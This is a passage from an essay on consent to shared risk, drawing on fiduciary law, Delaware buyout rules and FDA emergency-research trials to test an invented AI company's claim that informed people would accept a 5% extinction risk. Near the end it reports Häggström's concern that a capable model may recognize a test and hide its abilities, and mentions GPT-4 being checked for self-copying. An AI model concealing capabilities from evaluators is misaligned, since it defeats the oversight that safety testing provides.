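There is little evidence about how much the rule deters. The three men argued that a public finding of misconduct would be deterrent enough, and Lord Briggs replied that he was "by no means persuaded". Both sides were relying on their views of human nature. The experiments on lawsuits and valuations support the judges' belief that interest distorts judgment, but also suggest that some of the distortion would remain even without the profit.

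An order to hand over profits also depends on somebody being left to receive them. It can deter a trustee from taking a lease, and compensate the child if the trustee takes it anyway, but it can't compensate someone who died because of a fiduciary's decision. The law relies on other methods when lives are at risk.

### Asking people with no stake to approve

A controlling shareholder who wants to buy out the other shareholders has a conflict of interest, since he wants a low price and can influence the company negotiating with him. But he may also be the best buyer. Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, therefore allow such deals but examine them for "entire fairness", which covers both the price and the way the two sides reached it.

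The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, which owned 50.5% of UOP, bought the rest for $21 a share. Two directors of both companies had used UOP's information to calculate that Signal could pay up to $24 and still make a good investment. They told Signal, but not UOP's independent directors or its other shareholders. Most of the votes cast by the other shareholders favored the deal, but the Delaware Supreme Court gave their approval no weight because they had voted without this information. The court added in a footnote that the result might have been entirely different if an independent committee had negotiated for UOP.

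In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), the same court gave companies a strong incentive to use such committees. A holding company that owned 43% of M&F Worldwide offered $24 a share for the rest. It promised from the beginning not to go ahead unless an independent committee and a majority of the unaffiliated shareholders both agreed. The committee negotiated an increase to $25, and holders of about 65% of the unaffiliated shares voted in favour. The judges declined to examine the fairness of the deal because two groups without a conflict of interest had approved it.

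A small committee can hire advisers, study confidential documents and bargain, which thousands of scattered shareholders can't do. The vote protects shareholders from a committee that is too friendly to the buyer. The buyer must make the promise before bargaining begins, because it could otherwise offer a vote in return for a lower price. The committee must also be free to say no, and the shareholders must know the important facts and vote without coercion.

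The extra dollar is consistent with the committee having done its job, but it isn't proof, since buyers often start with a low offer and expect to raise it. The 65% approval also doesn't show that every shareholder consented. The remaining shareholders had to sell too, although they received the same price.

In 2024, in a case about the dating company Match Group, the Delaware Supreme Court held that controlling shareholders needed both protections, an independent committee and a vote, to avoid a fairness review in other kinds of deals as well. It also required every committee member to be independent. In March 2025, after several prominent companies had moved to other states or threatened to, Delaware's legislature relaxed these requirements. A controlling shareholder who takes a company private still needs both to qualify for the law's protection, but either one is enough for most other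 deals.

The episode shows a weakness in this kind of safeguard. The companies it restrained could take their business elsewhere, and the state had a financial reason to keep them. That weakness remains even if the double requirement made harmless deals slow and expensive, as supporters of the change could say.

### Acting before anyone can be asked

An unconscious patient who needs a transfusion can't agree to take part in a study. If researchers could never include such patients, doctors would go on giving them treatments that nobody had tested properly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a "narrow exception" for emergency research in its 1996 final rule, *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II*.

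An institutional review board, the ethics committee that oversees research at a hospital or university, must approve each study, and a licensed physician who isn't otherwise taking part in it must agree. The table follows the current online text of the federal regulation, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (eCFR).

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A serious need | Patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and doctors need scientific evidence to find out what works |
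| No chance to ask | Patients are too ill to consent, treatment must start before a legal representative could consent, and nobody can reasonably identify the patients in advance |
| Possible benefit to the patient | Animal studies and other evidence suggest that the treatment could help the people who get it, and its risks are reasonable compared with their condition and standard care |
| No practical alternative | Researchers couldn't practicably carry out the study if they needed everyone's consent |
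| Continued attempts to ask | Researchers work out how much time they have, try to reach a representative within it, and report their efforts to the board |
| Consent forms ready for use | The board approves a consent form and procedures, and researchers use them whenever they can |
| Additional protections | Researchers consult the affected communities, publish the plans and risks beforehand and the results afterwards, set up an independent committee to monitor the data, and try to give a relative the chance to object if no representative is available |

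Researchers must also tell the patient or her family about the study as soon as they can, and she may leave it at any time without losing any benefits. If a board refuses to approve a study, the sponsor must tell the FDA and any other board that is considering the same or a very similar study. A company therefore can't quietly try one board after another until one says yes.

A sponsor could meet every condition in the regulation without predicting whether the patients would have consented, and a confident prediction wouldn't excuse it from any condition. The possible benefit has to go to the patients themselves, so researchers can't justify the risk by pointing to people whom the results may save later. The exception ends as soon as somebody can give or refuse consent.

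Northfield Laboratories used this exception to test PolyHeme, a blood substitute made from expired donated blood. Ambulances usually carry no blood, and the salt solution crews give instead doesn't transport oxygen. PolyHeme does, so it might have kept people alive until they reached a hospital. Between 2003 and 2006, crews gave about 700 badly injured patients with low blood pressure a randomly chosen treatment, either PolyHeme or salt solution.

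The dispute was about what happened once patients reached hospital. Doctors gave patients in the comparison group donated blood if they needed it, but kept giving the PolyHeme group PolyHeme, up to six units in the first 12 hours. According to *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, a review of these products, Northfield wanted to imitate conditions in places where no blood is available, such as battlefields and remote areas. But half of the patients reached a hospital within 26 minutes, and the hospitals had plenty of blood.

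In an open letter in 2006, the bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued that the hospital part of the trial broke the first condition, because donated blood was neither unproven nor unsatisfactory. Defenders replied that donated blood has its own dangers, including inflammation that can damage organs. That might have been a good reason to compare the two treatments in hospital patients who could consent, but it is a weaker reason to withhold blood from those who couldn't, since the case for acting without consent was that ambulance crews had nothing better to offer.

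A patient might gladly accept PolyHeme in the ambulance but want ordinary blood once it was available. Northfield designed the trial, so it decided that patients who accepted the first part would also have to accept continued PolyHeme after that point. Asking whether an informed patient would accept the trial as a whole would have hidden this problem.

The design also limited what the results could show. Patients in the PolyHeme group went an average of 14.1 hours before receiving donated blood, compared with 1.5 hours in the other group. According to the review, doctors were instructed to withhold blood from the PolyHeme group for the first 12 hours, so the longer wait does not by itself show that PolyHeme worked.

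The trial's investigators reported in 2009 that 13.4% of patients assigned to PolyHeme had died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of the others. With about 350 patients in each group, a difference of this size could be due to chance. But Northfield had to show that PolyHeme was not worse than standard care by more than a set margin, and it failed. Another review, *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers*, reports that the FDA refused to approve the product in May 2009 and that Northfield filed for bankruptcy.

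The FDA's later refusal shows that independent review can stop an interested company from selling a product that hasn't passed its test. The earlier stage is less reassuring, because the FDA had allowed the trial and the participating hospitals' review boards had approved it, even though outside experts could point to a condition it seemed to break. Each board had to judge a plan the sponsor had written, and words such as "unsatisfactory" left a lot of room for argument.

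The same exception has also produced a clear success. Between May 2014 and October 2017, researchers in the PAMPer trial gave some patients plasma, the liquid part of blood, on helicopter flights to hospital. They changed nothing else about the patients' care. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* reports that mortality was 9.8 percentage points lower in the plasma group. Before the trial, the researchers consulted the communities involved and offered bracelets to anyone who wanted to opt out.

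PAMPer shows what patients could lose if the law banned all emergency research without consent. It doesn't show that the exception's conditions led to the good outcome, since reviewers had approved PolyHeme under the same conditions. A bracelet protects only people who have heard of the trial, asked for a bracelet and are wearing it when they crash.

The PAMPer researchers later interviewed patients and surrogates about the decision to include the patients without consent. Such interviews are about as close as medicine can get to checking a prediction of consent, and they can show researchers if many people would have refused. But even in a trial that went well, only relatives can answer for the patients who died.

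## Testing a claim about consent to AI risk

A company that claims to know what informed people would accept doesn't have to convince a court or a review board before it acts. Anyone can still test its claim, using the safeguards that medicine and law have developed for people who can't speak for themselves. The test has seven steps:

1. Write out the risk, the benefit, the alternative and the people affected.
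2. Find out whether those people can answer for themselves. If they can, ask them.
3. State each assumption about the imagined person's beliefs, attitude to risk and values, and recalculate her answer over the plausible range of each.
4. Base the assumptions on evidence about the people affected, and not on the claimant's own views.
5. Give the decision to people who don't gain from it, and appoint someone to argue the other side.
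6. Decide in advance who has to prove what, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive.
7. Let people review the decision and withdraw their agreement while withdrawing can still make a difference.

A claim that fails one of these steps may still be true, but nobody should use it to justify endangering other people until someone has fixed the problem.

### An invented claim

Suppose an AI company announces that fully informed people would accept a 5% risk of extinction in return for fast economic growth. The calculations below use the model in Jones's working paper.

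The first step requires more than the risk and benefit the company has named. The company hasn't said what will happen if it holds back, how fast the economy would grow, or whether the 5% covers one launch or every system it will ever build. Suppose it answers that it will launch one system, that growth will rise from 2% to 10% a year, and that nobody else will build anything similar if it holds back.

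For a person with a γ of 2, Jones's cut-off is then 4.9%. She refuses, but the margin is too small to mean much in such a simple model. A person with a γ of 3 refuses any risk above 1.9%, while a person with a γ of 1 accepts a risk of up to 36%.

The company could reply that AI will also cure diseases. If AI halved the death rate, someone with a γ of 2 would have a cut-off of 29% and would easily accept a 5% risk. But the company's claim would then depend on the medical benefits, which need their own evidence. The table shows how likely the halved death rate would have to be for each person to accept the risk, assuming that fast growth is certain if humanity survives.

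| Risk of extinction | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Accepts without it | 0.4% | 10% |
| 10% | Accepts without it | 17% | 27% |
| 20% | Accepts without it | 56% | 68% |

At a 5% risk, even the person with a γ of 3 accepts if there is just a one-in-ten chance that the death rate will be halved. So the claim isn't absurd, and a critic who rejects it should identify which input is wrong. But the 5% is the company's own estimate. If the risk is really 20%, the two more cautious people accept only if a halved death rate is more likely than not.

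Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He knows the technology well, but he also leads a company that would profit from it, so forecasters without a stake would have to check a prediction like this one. They would also have to estimate how the cures would change the death rate, since a woman who survives cancer at 85 may die of something else soon afterwards.

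Other inputs can also reverse the answer. The person with a γ of 2 would accept at most a 1.5% risk without medical gains if most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies and her own consumption grew by only 3% a year. If she got the full growth but weighted bad outcomes more heavily, with r(p) = p², she would accept at most a 2.5% risk without medical gains and 16% with a halved death rate.

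The company could also change the alternative against which its system is compared. If a rival had a 50% chance of building a system with the same benefits and a 10% risk, the cut-off for a γ of 2 would rise from 4.9% to about 7.5%. She would then accept without any medical promise, but only because of the danger from the rival.

So the company can defend only the conditional claim that a moderately cautious person would accept a 5% risk if she expected to share fully in the growth and saw some chance of a much longer life. Jones's model also gives weight to people born later, so a claim about people now alive would need a separate calculation. No calculation can show how many real people resemble this hypothetical person.

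### How the public differs from a patient

Unlike an unconscious patient, most people exposed to the company's risk can answer for themselves. Young children, people with severe dementia and future generations can't, so someone has to speak for them, but that is no reason to avoid asking everyone else.

Asking people is also easier than it used to be. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its AI model Claude, in 159 countries, in a single week. The political theorist Hélène Landemore gives this example in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. The interviewer asked how people used AI and what they hoped to use it for. A company could use the same method to ask what risks they would accept.

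The answers would come only from people who already use AI. Landemore also warns that AI models would distort the results when summarizing them, because the models' apparent values are often more extreme than the average person's. She would start with a quick consultation of this kind, add live online discussions between people, and finish with citizens' assemblies around the world and referendums where possible.

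A surrogate also decides for only one patient, so a wrong guess harms one person. A hospital can give one patient a transfusion and respect the refusal of a Jehovah's Witness. An AI launch puts everyone at risk, including those who would refuse, so even someone who knew all eight billion people's answers would still have to decide how many refusals should stop the launch.

Courts can settle a dispute about a kidney operation because they have authority over the surgeons, but no court has authority over everyone exposed to AI or every company that might build it. A guardian's refusal prevents an operation, but if one country refuses an AI launch, a company in another may go ahead and put the people who refused at risk.

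People also disagree more about the purpose of technology than about the purpose of medicine. Asveld explains that nearly everyone accepts the aim of curing disease, so medical consent is mainly meant to protect patients from deception and coercion. With technology, people often doubt that they need the product at all, so she thinks a consent procedure should cover the choices made before development. The invented company would ask for consent at the end, after choosing fast growth as its goal.

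Company law offers a closer comparison in one respect, because the vote in the M&F Worldwide buyout bound the shareholders who had opposed it. But those shareholders received the same price for their shares as everyone else. People who vote against an AI launch would face the same risk as those who vote for it, and no payment could compensate them if the AI killed them.

### Häggström's proposal

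Häggström calls for elections centred on AI risk, with well-informed voters, and his reasons go beyond extinction. He expects that even if AI companies' plans succeed, they will disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, so he thinks people should have a say either way.

He wants strict regulation first in the United States, where the leading companies are, and binding international agreements soon afterwards. But an American election would leave out about 96% of the world's population. International agreements would cover more people, but governments negotiate them, and many governments don't answer to voters.

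Even a fair election gives only a rough measure of what people think about one issue. A voter who cares most about health care may choose a candidate whose AI policy she dislikes, and the winner can still claim that voters approved it. A referendum would avoid this, but whoever wrote the question could influence the result. They could ask about the same launch with "Should developers be free to cure cancer?" or "Should developers be free to risk human extinction?"

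Häggström asks for a solid majority, but if 60% of the world's eight billion people agreed, 3.2 billion would still face a risk they hadn't accepted. Democracies often impose decisions on people who voted against them, and it may be fair to do so here. But a developer who won such a vote would have the public's permission without having the consent of each person exposed to the risk.

The vote could also go against Häggström, a possibility that anyone who proposes a vote has to accept. He cites polls suggesting that most people, at least in the West, want to slow the race to superintelligence, but informed voters might accept a 5% risk for the sake of cures. That wouldn't necessarily satisfy him, because he treats majority consent as a minimum and also wants developers to show that the risk is small.

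Nobody has yet informed a whole electorate about AI risk, so a company could reasonably object that a vote held now would measure only first impressions. Researchers have tried, on a much smaller scale, to find out what informed people think.

### What citizens' deliberations have measured

In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people learn about a subject, question experts, discuss what they have heard and make recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one of the best-documented assemblies on AI, held in French-speaking Switzerland over four days in November 2025. The center is part of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and funded the assembly with the Swiss foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz.

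The organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing to attend. They drew 40 members from these volunteers, weighting the draw to balance the group by characteristics such as age, sex, education and political views. The weighting corrected some of the differences between volunteers and other respondents. For example, 49% of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of all respondents and 37.5% of the final group.

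But only 2.5% of the people invited had volunteered, and people willing to spend two weekends on AI may feel differently about it from others of the same age and education. The group was also so small that if 24 of its 40 members had accepted a risk, the margin of error would have been about 15 percentage points, even with a random sample.

Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center introduced the members to AI, and two members of the Swiss parliament and a speaker from the organization CH++ also addressed them. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. By the end, they reported a more favourable view of AI on average, a statistically significant change. One of their 20 proposals calls for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. None of this shows that anyone steered the members, but if an AI company had organized the assembly, critics would have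 asked whether it had steered them.

In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members later asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but none of their proposals concerned how much risk of extinction to accept. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement*, predicts that in most countries AI safety won't come up in assemblies by default. So an organizer who wants to know how much extinction risk members would accept probably has to ask them.

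A much larger project asked people about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part in November 2025. The lab worked with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and its announcement doesn't identify who paid for the project. Academics and nonprofit organizations checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, and some also answered participants' questions.

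The participants supported using agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completed it. Developers need to know which conditions people attach to their agreement. But the guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that companies will build the agents. People who dislike a banking agent can also decline to use it, but they can't opt out of a risk of extinction.

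Other deliberations have had narrower subjects. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The lab compared them with control groups, which helps to separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of the news. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* describes how 29 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent about 40 hours in spring 2026 considering how their county should use AI.

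These projects show that ordinary people will spend days learning about AI and can produce detailed recommendations. They don't support the invented company's claim, because none of the four groups was asked what risk of extinction it would accept. Even if an assembly approved a launch, its members might mean only that the government should allow it. Some might still object to the risk for themselves or their children, so an organizer should ask about both the policy and the personal risk.

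### Who writes the briefing

Whoever briefs the members strongly influences what they believe. Attendees at the Harvard event on AI risk gave higher estimates of the danger after hearing a speaker who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. The Swiss members heard from an AI researcher and became more favourable to AI. The two groups answered different questions, and a person can like AI more while fearing it more. But a claimant who could choose the speakers would have a good chance of getting the answer he wanted.

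In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. The council would choose three sets of guiding principles for AI models, and companies that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of them. Members would first spend three months learning about AI from materials prepared by experts in government and industry. A federal body would help check the materials, but some of the people preparing them would have a stake in the outcome.

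A better method is to let each side write its own briefing and answer the other's. Organizers could also test how much the briefing affects people's answers by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. If 60% of people accept a 5% risk after one accurate briefing and 35% accept it after another, the company should report the result as a range from 35% to 60%.

Organizers could also ask each person whether she would accept a launch if the risk were 1%, 5% or 20%, and then whether her answer would change if AI brought growth but no medical gains. They would not need to tell her the actual probability, which experts could estimate separately. Xiyue makes a similar division in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), where assemblies judge how much risk society should bear and specialists diagnose technical incidents.

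This reduces the briefing's influence but doesn't remove it. Someone still has to describe what a successful launch would be like, and a description of cured children will affect people differently from a description of lost jobs. But a biased description that everyone can read is much easier to correct than a developer's private assumptions about what people want.

### Who decides and who argues back

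Under the fifth step, the invented company may present its case and answer questions, but it can't choose the assembly's members or decide what their answers mean. To copy the safeguard from the M&F Worldwide buyout, it would have to promise before the deliberation began not to launch without the assembly's approval, so that it couldn't ignore an answer it didn't like.

Governments have a stake too. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, point out that Washington and Beijing each fear giving the other an advantage by slowing down first. They support a global citizens' assembly that is independent of AI companies and national governments. It would have no power to enforce its decisions, while an assembly tied to a parliament has a clearer way to get its proposals acted on. The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia plans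 to let all members of its parliament join a debate on an assembly's proposals about AI in public services, according to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*.

Someone should also represent the people who would refuse, as Jerry Strunk's guardian ad litem represented him in court. This advocate would need access to the company's safety records and funding the company doesn't control. She would probably come to favour her own side, but everyone would know her role. If a critic claimed that informed people would refuse, the advocate should instead represent people who might accept, such as patients with no other hope of a cure.

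### What outside evaluators check

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods are safe, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

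Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators inside the company could correct this weakness by finding out what it had omitted.

Landemore and Tang object that evaluators can't reassure a rival company or government when AI companies both engage them and define the acceptable level of risk. Much the same applies to the public. An evaluator can confirm that a company kept the risk below the limit it set, but that doesn't show that anyone outside the company agreed to that limit.

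Legislation has so far concentrated on transparency. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). Amodei now also calls for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, although passengers also choose whether to board an aircraft that has passed inspection.

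Transparency and testing can make consent better informed, but they are not a way to obtain it. Outside evaluators could give people a risk estimate that doesn't come only from the developer. They could also check whether the developer keeps to the conditions people set. This matters because, as Amodei argues, the risk depends on how companies build AI.

Häggström doubts that current tests can estimate the risk reliably. Tests cannot cover every situation a model will meet, and a capable model may recognize a test and hide what it can do. Testers also have to run the model inside the company before anyone knows whether it is safe. If he is right, asking people for consent shortly before a public release may be too late, because the company may already have exposed them to some of the risk.

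### When the evidence is inconclusive

Häggström describes an early case in which the people in charge went ahead despite unresolved doubts about a risk to everyone. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three physicists investigated and found this very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The project carried out the test in July 1945. Häggström sees a similar pattern in 2023, when OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-4 probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, called for further research, and released the model.

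A rule about the burden of proof settles in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Häggström would require developers to show before deployment that the risk is small, and the same rule can apply to consent. Suppose a launch needs the approval of 60% of the public, and 62% of a representative sample approve, with a margin of error of four points. The true figure could be below 60%, so the developer hasn't proved that the public consents and shouldn't launch.

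Delay can also lead to deaths, so the rule should set a date for asking again and state what evidence would change the answer. A refusal would then mean "not yet", and the company would know what to work on.

The hypothetical company's claim fails under this rule. Its calculation is plausible for some people, but the company has no independent evidence for the medical promise and no evidence about what the people affected would choose. It could get evidence about their choices by paying for a deliberation that somebody else designs and runs.

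### Keeping the right to change one's mind

A patient in emergency research can leave the trial once she wakes up, but people can't withdraw from an AI launch that kills them. They may not be able to withdraw from a successful launch either, if millions of copies of the system are already running. People therefore must have the chance to refuse before each irreversible step, which for some systems may mean before training.

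Permission for one launch also shouldn't cover the next. Seven launches, each with an independent 5% risk, carry a combined risk of about 30%. A person with a γ of 2 would accept at most 29% in exchange for fast growth and a halved death rate, so the company couldn't defend the whole series by showing that she would accept the first launch.

People can also learn more or change their minds. The Effective Altruism Forum post on a world citizens' assembly describes a hypothetical global assembly in the early 1970s that treated climate change as a problem for the distant future. Decades later, politicians could have cited its conclusion as a reason to do nothing. An assembly on AI could similarly approve a system that turns out to be dangerous, or block one that turns out to be safe. If people accept a 5% risk and evaluators later find that it is 10%, the developer has to stop and ask them again.
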